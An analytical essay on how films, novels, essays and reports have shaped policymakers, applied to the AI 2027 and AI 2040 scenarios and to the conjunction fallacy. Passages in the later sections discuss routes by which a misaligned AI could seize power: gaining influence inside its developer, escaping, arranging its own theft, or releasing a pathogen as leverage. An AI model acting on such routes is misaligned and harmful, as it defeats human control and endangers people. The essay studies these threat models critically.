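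None of these experiments isolates the effect of clear prose. The Brazilian mayors heard a clear summary, but the researchers did not give other mayors an unclear one for comparison. Researchers who write a statistical message for a study normally make it short and readable, so their "report" is already much better written than many real ones. An official may be choosing between a lively scenario and 90 pages of dense prose written by a committee. In that case the scenario would have a larger advantage than the experiments suggest, and a competent editor could remove much of that advantage by making the report clearer, without adding any characters.

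The experiments also provide little evidence about how much the author matters. Green and Brock changed the label on their story from newspaper report to magazine fiction, which altered its apparent source but not its author's reputation. It seems quite likely that Situational Awareness and AI 2027 would have had fewer readers in Washington if written by people who had never worked at OpenAI, but this is a guess based on how people behave in general.

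A fairly cheap experiment could settle some of this. If the AI Futures Project kept one of its plainer drafts, researchers could give congressional staff either that draft, the published scenario or a well-edited report with the same forecasts, and tell only half of each group who wrote it. A week later, they could ask the staff what they remembered and believed, and whether they had mentioned the text to anyone. Staff are easier to recruit than members of Congress and probably do more of the reading.

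### From three pages to 165

All these results are harder to apply to *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* because of their length. Green and Brock's longest experimental story about the mall was nine pages. Ashkinaze's participants wrote for about six minutes, and Hoes and Gilardi used headlines. *AI 2027* has about 50 pages without its supplements, and *Situational Awareness* has 165.

A longer text could have a larger effect, because the reader has more time to become absorbed and meets the main idea repeatedly. Choi and colleagues found that longer environmental messages influenced behaviour more than shorter ones. Some of the experiments in Rahmani and colleagues used whole feature films or television series, so long stories can persuade too. But that may not hold for a long web page, because readers have to keep scrolling instead of just sitting through a two-hour film.

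The bigger problem is that participants in an experiment usually finish the text, while a minister can stop at any point. Green and Brock also excluded a few students who could not answer enough questions about the plot. The average view of the 80,000 Hours video covered less than half of it, and even Douthat soon put the scenario aside. Results from people who read to the end therefore probably overstate the effect of a long text on someone who only opens it. They may also understate a story's advantage over a report, if a story is more likely to keep that person reading.

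Most of *AI 2027* is a story, so research on narrative applies to it fairly directly, allowing for its length. The research applies to *Situational Awareness* mainly for an official who read only the opening, since the rest is closer to a long, opinionated and unusually well-written report.

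## How have earlier stories and earlier reports fared with political leaders?

Political leaders have watched films and read novels, essays and reports about new dangers for decades, and some of these cases are documented. In enough of them to suggest a pattern worth testing, a story led a leader to ask whether something could really happen, and experts or a report provided the answer. If influence usually works this way, scenarios and dry reports serve different purposes, and a story may achieve very little if the leader doesn't ask anyone about it.

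### Reagan's question about WarGames

On 4 June 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened in cinemas, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David. In the film, a teenager unwittingly breaks into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks, but he put down his index cards and told them the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) bases its account of the meeting and Vessey's answer on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library.

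The White House's official log, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), supports the dates. It lists the film on the Saturday and a 44-minute meeting with congressional leaders about arms talks on the Wednesday. It doesn't record what was discussed, so the account of the question depends on memories that Kaplan collected some three decades later.

Kaplan writes that the question led, after 15 months of memos and studies, to NSDD-145, a directive on the security of telecommunications and computers that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), who became the directive's main author. Latham could answer quickly because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and assumed that others could do the same to the United States.

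The film was also better informed than most thrillers. Its writers had visited NORAD, where, according to MEL Magazine, the commander told them that the Pentagon was always trying to get humans out of the loop. They weren't sure that an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had helped design software for the real NORAD machine. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open. Ware had been warning about networked computers since 1967. In effect, his warning reached the president through the film, and Latham, a longtime friend of his, then confirmed it.

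*WarGames* fits the pattern very well, but that doesn't mean the film caused the directive. Kaplan's claim that Ware's warnings went unheeded for decades is too strong. The Pentagon had already issued a directive on computer security in December 1972, which the Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) lists as the policy it replaced. The NSA had housed a centre for evaluating computer security since 1981. Warner (2015), in *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government*, counts the American government and military among the first to warn of the dangers.

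An early draft of NSDD-145 also has a bureaucratic history separate from *WarGames*. The CIA's copy of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) comes with a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, 12 weeks after Reagan saw the film, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the White House draft nor the routing sheet mentions the film.

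According to the sheet, the new draft did make one large change from the 1977 policy by covering computers. That would be expected if Reagan's question had mattered, but the NSA also stood to gain a say over far more equipment, and the CIA objected. CIA papers from the following winter show that the agency's deputy director got computers taken out again, and that by early February 1984 the NSA had written another draft with everything the CIA disliked back in it. For some months, the part of the policy that *WarGames* was about had disappeared, and nobody in these papers appeals to the president's interest to save it. The papers run to only a few pages, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the film had become a small part of the argument by then.

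In August 1983 the press reported that a group of teenagers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, which gave the government another reason to act. Since a revision of the 1977 policy was also in progress, the government would probably have produced some directive on computers within a few years even without the film. The film most likely brought the directive forward and made it easier for people like Latham to be heard, which is still a larger effect than anyone has shown for *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*.

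The signed directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of these systems. He could examine government systems for weaknesses, but only with the approval of the department concerned. Private companies would get encouragement, advice and some help. Kaplan goes further than the text when he says that the directive put the NSA in charge of all business and personal networks. The directive also continued programmes begun under the 1977 policy. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors the following June, called it a positive step, broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended.

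Other members of Congress were less pleased. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, didn't want to give a spy agency power over civilian computers when it was barred from watching Americans, and he won passage of a law that overrode the directive. The president's question had helped put computer security on the agenda, but neither the question nor the film settled who should be responsible for it.

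Vessey needed only a week to answer Reagan partly because people already knew that an outsider could dial into a military computer, and Ware could point to the open port. Some of *AI 2027* can be checked in the same way. If a vice president asked whether Chinese spies could steal a model's weights from an American laboratory, security specialists could give him a fairly good answer. If he asked whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers, he would get a range of opinions, and the answer would depend largely on whom he asked.

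### What Reagan wrote about The Day After

Four months after *WarGames*, Reagan watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which a nuclear attack destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and this time there is a record in his own words. Craig (*The Day After*, 2023) says Reagan asked to see the film over his chief of staff's objections, and argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

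In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, Reagan wrote that the film *The Day After* was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". Writers usually quote that line, but less often the end of the entry, where he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Both aims were already his policy.

Reagan was blunter in another *Diary Entry* (1983), written on 18 November, two days before *The Day After* was broadcast. He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration was going to "take it over" and say it showed why the government must keep doing what it was doing. Secretary of State George Shultz would appear on ABC right after the film to make that case. About 100 million Americans watched, according to the Reagan Foundation's note on Reagan's diary entry for that evening. White House staff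 answered calls from a script, *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983). They were to thank callers, assure them that nothing mattered more to the president than preventing nuclear war, and ask whether he was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of weapons. Their tally sheet had a separate line for callers who had been frightened by the film.

This was staff work of a kind, but it was meant to manage the public's reaction. Reagan doesn't seem to have asked anyone whether the film was accurate, and no known study or directive came out of it. Gizmodo concludes that he thought the film validated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union. That is nearly the opposite of Craig's reading, and it fits the diary better.

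Craig is right that Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union changed. In January 1984 Reagan gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech, and he went on to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. But his diary points to causes other than the film. In the same entry in which he dismissed the film as propaganda, Reagan described a talk with Shultz about setting up channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone should tell them that no one in Washington intended to do so. The war scare of autumn 1983, when Moscow seems to have feared a surprise attack, strengthened this view. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), Reagan looked at the intelligence on the scare, thought perhaps the Soviets really were frightened of the United States, and said he would like to explore this with them face to face.

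Reagan also had official briefings to tell him what a nuclear war would do, so he did not depend on the film for that. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a crash course in nuclear command that he took in November 1981. In February 1982 the Joint Chiefs briefed him on the full war plan, with a prediction of up to 80 million American losses after a Soviet attack, according to History News Network. On 18 November 1983 he had another briefing, which the Chiefs had spent two years preparing at his request, and he called it "a most sobering experience". His diary records both the film and the generals' presentation as upsetting, so it would be hard to show that the film had more effect on him.

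A diary is an imperfect guide to what moves its author, especially since the experiments suggest that a story can influence people without their realising it. Perhaps the images from Kansas stayed with Reagan and made him readier to deal with Gorbachev. Still, he wrote that a film designed to make people fear nuclear weapons gave him a reason to carry on. Officials could easily react to *AI 2027* in the same way, since someone who already wants to beat China can finish the scenario more convinced that America needs to stay ahead.

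### Clinton and The Cobra Event

Bill Clinton's reading of *The Cobra Event* is closer to the *WarGames* case. Richard Preston, whose nonfiction book *The Hot Zone* had made many Americans aware of Ebola, published the thriller in 1997. In it, a mad scientist releases an engineered virus in New York that makes its victims mutilate themselves. Crowley writes in *Germs*, a review of a book about biological weapons, that a molecular biologist at a South Carolina gathering that year urged Clinton to read the novel. According to Crowley, it "badly spooked the president", who began urging others to read it. The *New York Times* reported in August 1998 that Clinton had also asked intelligence experts to judge how credible it was.

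Time quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw on what followed. In April 1998, "as a result of having read" the novel, Clinton held a meeting with scientists and Cabinet members about bioterrorism. The briefing impressed him, and he asked the experts what to do. That June he asked Congress for nearly $300 million in extra biodefence spending, and later that year Congress paid for a national stockpile of medicines and vaccines. The sequence was the same as for *WarGames*, but the result came sooner and involved more money.

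In an interview archived by the American Presidency Project, Clinton was asked about the threat from technology and said he had found futuristic novels useful because "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". He was especially interested in Preston's account of his sources for *The Cobra Event*, which he found fairly credible. He was reading the novel partly as research. *AI 2027*, with its notes and supplements, can be read the same way.

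Preston did have good sources, but Time notes that others quickly debunked the idea that a virus like his could exist. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg had reportedly advised him to replace the anthrax in his original story with this less plausible germ, and to have the villain die of it, to avoid helping or inspiring real imitators. Lederberg was also among the scientists who met Clinton in April 1998 so, as with Ware, someone who had helped make the story convincing later helped advise the president on how seriously to take the danger.

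The experts knew to ignore the novel's exaggerations, and the government stocked up against diseases that exist, so one could say the system worked. But a leader frightened by a story will tend to summon people who work on that danger, and few of them are likely to say that it deserves less money. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) made a version of this complaint at the time, calling the spending an exaggerated response to a work of fiction and asking whether this was "any way to make public policy".

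That criticism probably overstates the novel's influence. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Clinton signed a counterterrorism directive that June, and in 1996 Congress paid for training to help American cities cope with chemical and biological attacks. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to attack a city. Clinton's officials were already worried, and they had programmes that could absorb new money. *The Cobra Event* seems to have raised Clinton's personal interest in a subject his government was already acting on.

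### Kennan's telegram and the military reading of containment

George Kennan's Long Telegram is the most famous essay to have changed how Washington thought, and Fortune has compared Aschenbrenner's ambitions to it. In February 1946 Kennan was the second-ranking American diplomat in Moscow. Stalin had just given a speech that alarmed Washington, the Soviet government was refusing to join the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the State Department wanted to know why. Kennan replied on 22 February with more than 5,000 words. He argued that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their rule, so friendly gestures would not win them over. But he also thought they were cautious and would usually back down when they met firm resistance.

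Kennan's telegram contains no plot and few statistics. Much like *Situational Awareness*, it is written with great confidence and in memorable prose. It spread through senior officials. The navy secretary, James Forrestal, had it copied and assigned it to large numbers of senior officers. In the summer of 1946, two of President Truman's aides, Clark Clifford and George Elsey, drew on Kennan's ideas for a long report to the president on relations with Moscow. Kennan himself soon returned to Washington, where he lectured at the National War College and then, from May 1947, ran the State Department's new planning staff.

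Kennan's telegram answered a question officials had already asked, whereas in the Reagan and Clinton cases the question came after the story. In his memoirs, published in 1967, Kennan attributed much of the telegram's success to this timing. He judged that the State Department would have disapproved of it six months earlier and found it redundant six months later. Arguments about Stalin's intentions had been going on for months, so the telegram probably gave officials a theory for a policy that many of them were already moving towards. Aschenbrenner also had some luck with timing, but nobody in government had asked him for an analysis. Kennan worked for the department that asked, and he sent his answer through its own channels.

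The later history of Kennan's argument is a warning to anyone who writes for powerful readers. In July 1947 he published "The Sources of Soviet Conduct" in *Foreign Affairs* under the pseudonym "X", recommending a patient but firm "containment" of Soviet expansion. A journalist identified him within days. Because Kennan now ran the planning staff, readers took the article as a statement of official policy, and Walter Lippmann wrote a series of columns attacking it as a plan to confront the Soviets wherever they chose to push.

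Kennan later insisted that he had meant the political containment of a political threat. He meant helping western Europe recover so that its voters wouldn't turn to communism, and he did not expect the Red Army to invade. In 1950 his successor at the planning staff, Paul Nitze, led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret paper that called for a large military build-up. Kennan disagreed with it. The Korean War began that June, and American defence spending roughly tripled.

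Kennan was partly to blame for the military reading of containment, as he admitted. The X article speaks of applying "counter-force" at "constantly shifting geographical and political points", and readers could hardly have known that he meant loans and diplomacy. The telegram had similarly called Soviet power highly sensitive to "the logic of force", although it also said that the problem could be solved without a general war. Neither text specified what kind of force he meant or in which countries to use it. Leaving his most important word undefined made it easier for other officials to interpret his argument in ways that suited their own departments and the events of the day. Nitze's reading might still have remained one paper among many without the Korean War.

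### Two reports that governments asked for

Dry reports have influenced governments more than their reputation suggests, at least when somebody in power has asked for them. One example is the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the 15-member commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The report is 756 pages long, more than four times the length of *Situational Awareness*, so very few members of Congress are likely to have read all of it.

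The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence released recommendations in batches before its final report, and wrote many of them as draft legislation that congressional staff could paste into a bill. Some became law before the final report came out. The defence act for the 2021 fiscal year, which Congress passed two months earlier, set up a task force to plan shared computing resources for AI researchers and moved the Pentagon's AI centre higher up the chain of command, both in line with the Commission's advice.

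The Commission also wanted a 40% tax credit for building chip factories in the United States. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included a 25% credit, along with tens of billions of dollars in grants. The credit is weaker evidence of the Commission's influence, because carmakers had been running out of chips, the industry was lobbying hard, and members of Congress had introduced similar bills before the final report appeared. Congress has not adopted some of the Commission's more original ideas, such as a Digital Service Academy, a new university to train technologists for the government.

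Congress asked for the Commission's advice because it was worried about China and the pace of the technology, and no story seems to have prompted the request. The Commission also had advantages that an independent author can't easily copy. Members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners, who included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and its staff could spend two years finding out which proposals had a sponsor. Its success is evidence that it helps to make a specific request to people who can grant it, but it is weak evidence on whether dry prose persuades anyone.

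The International AI Safety Report has had less visible effect, though its sponsors were at least as powerful. Governments commissioned it after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, chairs it, and some 30 countries and several international bodies nominated its advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026. The report covers much of the same ground as *AI 2027*, including loss of control, but it presents evidence and disagreements rather than a story.

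Bengio's report deliberately doesn't recommend policies. This probably made it easier for so many governments to take part, but it also means the report gives officials no specific action to take. Governments have mostly used it as background for summits, and it has not set the agenda at those summits. The first full edition came out 13 days before Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He later said he had read *AI 2027*, but there is no sign that he has read Bengio's report.

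Bengio's report may still have influence through civil servants, who have no reason to announce what they read. In California, a group of experts appointed by the governor cited it in their own report of June 2025, a few months before the state passed its law on frontier AI. The California report was much closer to a specific bill than Bengio's was. Bengio's report may also become useful later. If a minister asked whether the events in *AI 2027* could really happen, a careful adviser might well consult it first.

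### Unread reports and forgotten films

Many policy reports have few readers. In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (2014), Doerte Doemeland and James Trevino, who both worked at the Bank, counted how often people downloaded its policy reports. More than 31% had never been downloaded, and only about 13% had been downloaded 250 times or more. Nearly 87% had never been cited. Reports that cost more to produce, and those about larger middle-income countries, tended to be downloaded more often.

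These figures measure only downloads, so they don't prove that nobody reads reports, as people often claim. A finance ministry that commissioned a study may have received it by email or on paper, and its officials may have discussed it with the Bank's staff for months, without adding a download. A report with only five readers can change a policy if those readers have influence over it. Still, it is hard to believe that all of the undownloaded reports had such readers, and the authors themselves treated the numbers as a problem.

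The Bank could count its failures because its website records how often its reports are downloaded. Hardly anyone keeps a similar count for stories, so the survivorship problem is worse for them than for essays about AI. Reagan's film log is a partial exception. On the two nights before *WarGames*, he and Nancy Reagan watched *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who have criminals killed, and no directive on either subject is known to have followed. They watched more than 300 films during his presidency. Historians argue about the influence of perhaps two or three of them, so the success rate was around 1% or less, even with a president who loved films and took them seriously. Most of the films weren't trying to change policy, so a fairer count would leave out the comedies and westerns.

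Clinton's interview contains a similar case. Right after mentioning *The Cobra Event*, he brought up another book he had read, in which terrorists shut down the telephone networks of the Northeast and the Midwest. He didn't give its title, and it doesn't appear in the usual histories of how novels shape policy. The book may have made him worry more about attacks on infrastructure, or he may simply have enjoyed it.

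Outsiders don't know what Vance did after reading *AI 2027*. If he asked an adviser whether any of it could happen, the adviser's reply would be the best possible evidence of influence, but it may not become public for a long time. The CIA did not release its copy of the draft computer security directive until November 2007, 24 years after Reagan watched *WarGames*.

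## Does a detailed scenario mislead readers about probability?

Every detail added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true. "An invasion and a break in relations" can't be more probable than "a break in relations", because countries can break off relations for many other reasons. Yet the longer version often feels more likely. If an official believes *AI 2027* more readily because it is so specific, the format has misled them, even if the authors were honest.

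### Poland, floods and heart attacks

Judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of the events it contains is called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983, and one of their experiments comes quite close to the case of *AI 2027*. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few extreme answers distort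 less than ordinary averages.)

The forecasters therefore rated the more detailed story more than three times as likely. They made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, about oil: they gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood.

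People seem more likely to make the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one alone when they see a causal link between them. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the question paired one man's heart attack with another, unrelated man's age, only 29% made the mistake. *AI 2027* also links its events causally. China steals the weights because OpenBrain is ahead, and the committee hesitates to shut down Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. These links make the plot coherent, but they probably also inflate readers' estimates of how likely the whole scenario is.

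Picturing an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, people who had imagined an event later judged it more likely, though they had learned nothing new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Readers of AI 2027 may overestimate the likelihood of its scenario for the same reason, because the detail makes Agent-4 easy to picture.

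### How serious is the fallacy?

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. Nobody saw both questions, so no forecaster contradicted himself. Perhaps those asked only about a suspension couldn't think of a reason for one, while the question that mentioned Poland supplied one. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the second group's may have been more sensible. *AI 2027* could help its readers in the same way, by showing them a route to disaster they had never considered.

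That reading doesn't explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results. In another experiment, students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was another with an extra green roll added at the front, so whenever it came up, the shorter one did too. The longer sequence looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students playing for real money chose it. The students saw the two options side by side, and neither contained any new information.

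The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a different criticism. He argued that many such biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example describes a woman called Linda, whose personality suggests she is a feminist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, people can more easily see that the second group is part of the first. Collins has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach, but much less for his wish to discredit the original findings.

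To counter this effect, an adviser could ask a minister to imagine 100 futures in which companies automate AI research, then estimate in how many China steals the leading model, and in how many of those a committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Explaining the logic may also help. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students the arguments for each of the two dice sequences, 76% picked the valid argument, although a similar explanation worked much less well for the Linda problem.

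None of these studies used *AI 2027*, and nobody appears to have measured how likely its readers think the scenario is. It is reasonable to expect the detail to inflate their estimates somewhat, since it did so even for professional forecasters, but nobody knows by how much.

### Ten steps and five routes

Adding detail to a scenario can make it much less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step convincing will probably estimate a much higher chance.

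But a scenario's authors can reply that the probability of the outcome matters more than the probability of any one route to it. Suppose five routes of this kind lead to the same outcome, each with an 11% chance, and that they are independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.89 to the fifth power, or about 56%. The outcome therefore has about a 44% chance of happening by at least one route, even though any particular story about it is probably wrong.

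A single vivid story can therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance of the route it describes, and to underestimate the chance of the outcome because they don't think of the other four routes.

The 43% figure depends heavily on the routes being independent, but real routes usually share steps. If all five routes start with the same few steps, they all fail when any one of those steps fails. In the table, each route has ten steps at 80% each, and only the number of shared steps changes.

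| Steps that all five routes share | Chance that at least one route reaches the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| The first three | 35% |
| The first seven | 20% |
| All ten | 11% |

Much of the dispute about *AI 2027* is about which row applies. In his AXRP interview, Lifland discusses several ways a misaligned system could take power. Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain and gains influence as people come to rely on it. A system could instead escape, or arrange for China to "steal" it, as happens in another writer's scenario. It could also release a pathogen and give the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Lifland thinks escape is usually the worse strategy, because the leading companies control most of the chips, but he doesn't rule it out.

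All of these routes require the same three steps before they diverge: a company builds a system far more capable than today's, the system acquires goals of its own, and the developers miss or ignore the problem. A critic who doubts one of these steps has a reason to doubt every route, and gains little by attacking the details of Agent-4's plan. Readers who accept all three should be nearly as worried even if that plan turns out to be impossible. The scenario format tends to make this hard to see, because it presents the shared steps and the incidental ones in the same tone.

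Counting steps is also easy to abuse. A critic can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and lowering the probability a little at each one. The stages often make one another more likely. For example, a government whose lead has just shrunk because of a theft is more likely to choose speed than one with a comfortable lead.

### What Lifland claims for the details

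Lifland accepts that most of the details in *AI 2027* are unlikely. The team wanted the scenario to be "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". On the largest questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many specifics they didn't expect to come true. A vaguer forecast would be more likely to be true, but it would give critics less to argue with and let its authors avoid hard questions.

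The AI's goals are the clearest example. In the scenario, the systems come to value things for their own sake that would be useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalls the team giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He says AI goals are so hard to predict that any specific answer would be unlikely, but the team forced itself to choose one. He likewise treats the safety techniques that OpenBrain tries as plausible examples.

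He is also less sure about extinction than the race ending suggests. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, although many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would slow the machines' industrial build-out only slightly, so even very slight concern for humans might save them. The team was much more confident that humans would lose control before that point, and considers this close to settled once everybody defers to misaligned systems that run everything.

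Together, these estimates make the published race ending unlikely. If the two are independent, fewer than one in ten AI takeovers would involve both the goals in the scenario and the death of everyone. This doesn't refute the warning, because losing control to a system with some other goal would be a disaster even if it kept some people alive. But the biological weapon, which might be all an official remembers, is one of the parts of the scenario that Lifland would defend least.

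Summaries of AI 2027 tend to keep the extinction outcome. The economics writer James Pethokoukis describes the scenario's race ending as a superintelligence that releases a bioweapon and kills everyone. The AI 2027 team's later summary says it "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which leaves out the possibility that people lose control and survive.

These doubts are hard to express in the story itself. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* points out that it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A scenario has to pick one path, so it doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about or which parts the conclusion depends on. The team's notes and supplements include this information, but readers have to open them to see it.

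### Can a story expose a bad plan?

The AI Futures Project argues that detail is useful for testing policies as well as for making scenarios readable. In what it calls scenario scrutiny, a writer tries to produce a detailed, plausible story in which a policy is carried out and makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government or company in the story has already done everything that serves its interests. If nobody can write such a story, that is a strong sign that the policy won't work, though writing one is only a first test. The team compares the story to a blueprint, which a client would be foolish not to ask for but which doesn't entitle a building firm to the job.

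Some proposals turn out to have little content. Supporters of "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may have no idea what it would involve. Other proposals rest on a poor analogy. Governments have retrained workers whose jobs were taken over by earlier machines, but anyone writing a story about AI that can soon do all intellectual work has to specify which jobs the retrained workers would move into, and how long AI would take to learn those too. A plan to "beat China" to AGI leaves out what happens afterward, which a story would have to cover. The team quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead once Beijing had declared a national emergency and started to catch up.

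The team also applies the method to legal liability for AI developers. A law that makes OpenBrain pay for damage would do little to change the choice about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The team concedes that liability could still help in other futures, or as part of a larger package of policies. That concession matters, since a policy that fails in *AI 2027* may have failed because the scenario is wrong.

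The best evidence for the method is a mistake the team found in its own work. While drafting its next scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had built an AI that surpassed the best human programmers. It then realised the two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance, much of which did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and changed its current policy priorities to match. An abstract argument for a treaty could easily have missed this problem. But one example from the method's inventors doesn't show that it leads to better policies in general, and no one seems to have tested that.

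An author can also protect a plan without meaning to, because the same person writes the plan and decides how everyone responds to it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that war games are a harder test, since somebody has the job of breaking the plan. His example is a Japanese rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans attacked from the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know the fleet was coming, but the Americans did know and were waiting for it.

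### One story or several?

The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk of writing a scenario is that its authors will rely on it too much. Anyone who has imagined a future in painstaking detail finds it easier to picture than the futures nobody has written down, and so may overestimate its chances. Carroll's students did something similar after much less effort. (The effect on the team can't have been overwhelming, since Kokotajlo's median year for AGI moved later while he was working on *AI 2027*.)

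The usual remedy is to read or write several scenarios. A 2020 Brookings analysis of how governments use scenarios warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on a first estimate and never properly revise it. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that several scenarios can lead people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. He argued that the conjunction fallacy may even be useful when people consider several competing scenarios, because they are normally too sure of their expectations and a detailed story makes a neglected possibility feel real enough to take into account. On this view, the bias still does harm when only one story benefits from it.

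*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out new British government policies so that officials can add their own and test them in each future. An official who reads all five is less likely to mistake one for a prediction. But five short narratives can't follow a chain of decisions as closely as *AI 2027* does, and presenting them side by side may suggest that they are equally likely.

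*AI 2027* has two endings, but they share everything up to October 2027, so readers see only one version of the earlier steps. The team hoped other people would write alternatives. Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by how few good ones appeared, especially given how much attention the scenario got. Kokotajlo later said he was pleased to see one, *Europe 2031*, although he doesn't agree with all of it.

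### AI 2040: a story about what should happen

AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. It is a recommendation and "*not* our best guess" about the future. The authors have governments adopt Plan A because they think governments should, but they mean what follows as a prediction of what adopting it would lead to.

In the story, AI becomes a dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Without the deal, companies would have automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed soon after. The deal delays superintelligence to 2040. The team chose a later default year than in *AI 2027* because it is uncertain about the timing and wants its scenarios to differ.

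In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but is not a listed author, explains how the deal works. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of the existing chips. All research and training of new models happens in the open, where other countries and outside scientists can study it, while people's everyday use of AI stays private.

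Asking what happens next clearly shaped the plan. For example, China might hide the remaining 1.5% of the chips and use them to train a dangerous military AI. The team calculates that this would take more than a decade, which is one reason the plan aims for superintelligence in 2040 instead of delaying it indefinitely. The deal might also collapse after a few years of building data centres. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 100 times as much computing power might make AI research about ten times faster, so the race that followed would be even more dangerous than the one the deal had stopped. Plan A therefore gives both countries switches that destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

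These are real difficulties, and a shorter proposal might not have mentioned them. But the plan doesn't test its least likely step, which is that the American government makes the right choices. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. With this assumption, the team gets the long, safe slowdown that it couldn't make realistic for *AI 2027*. This is a fair way to find out whether a policy would work once adopted, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone would adopt it.

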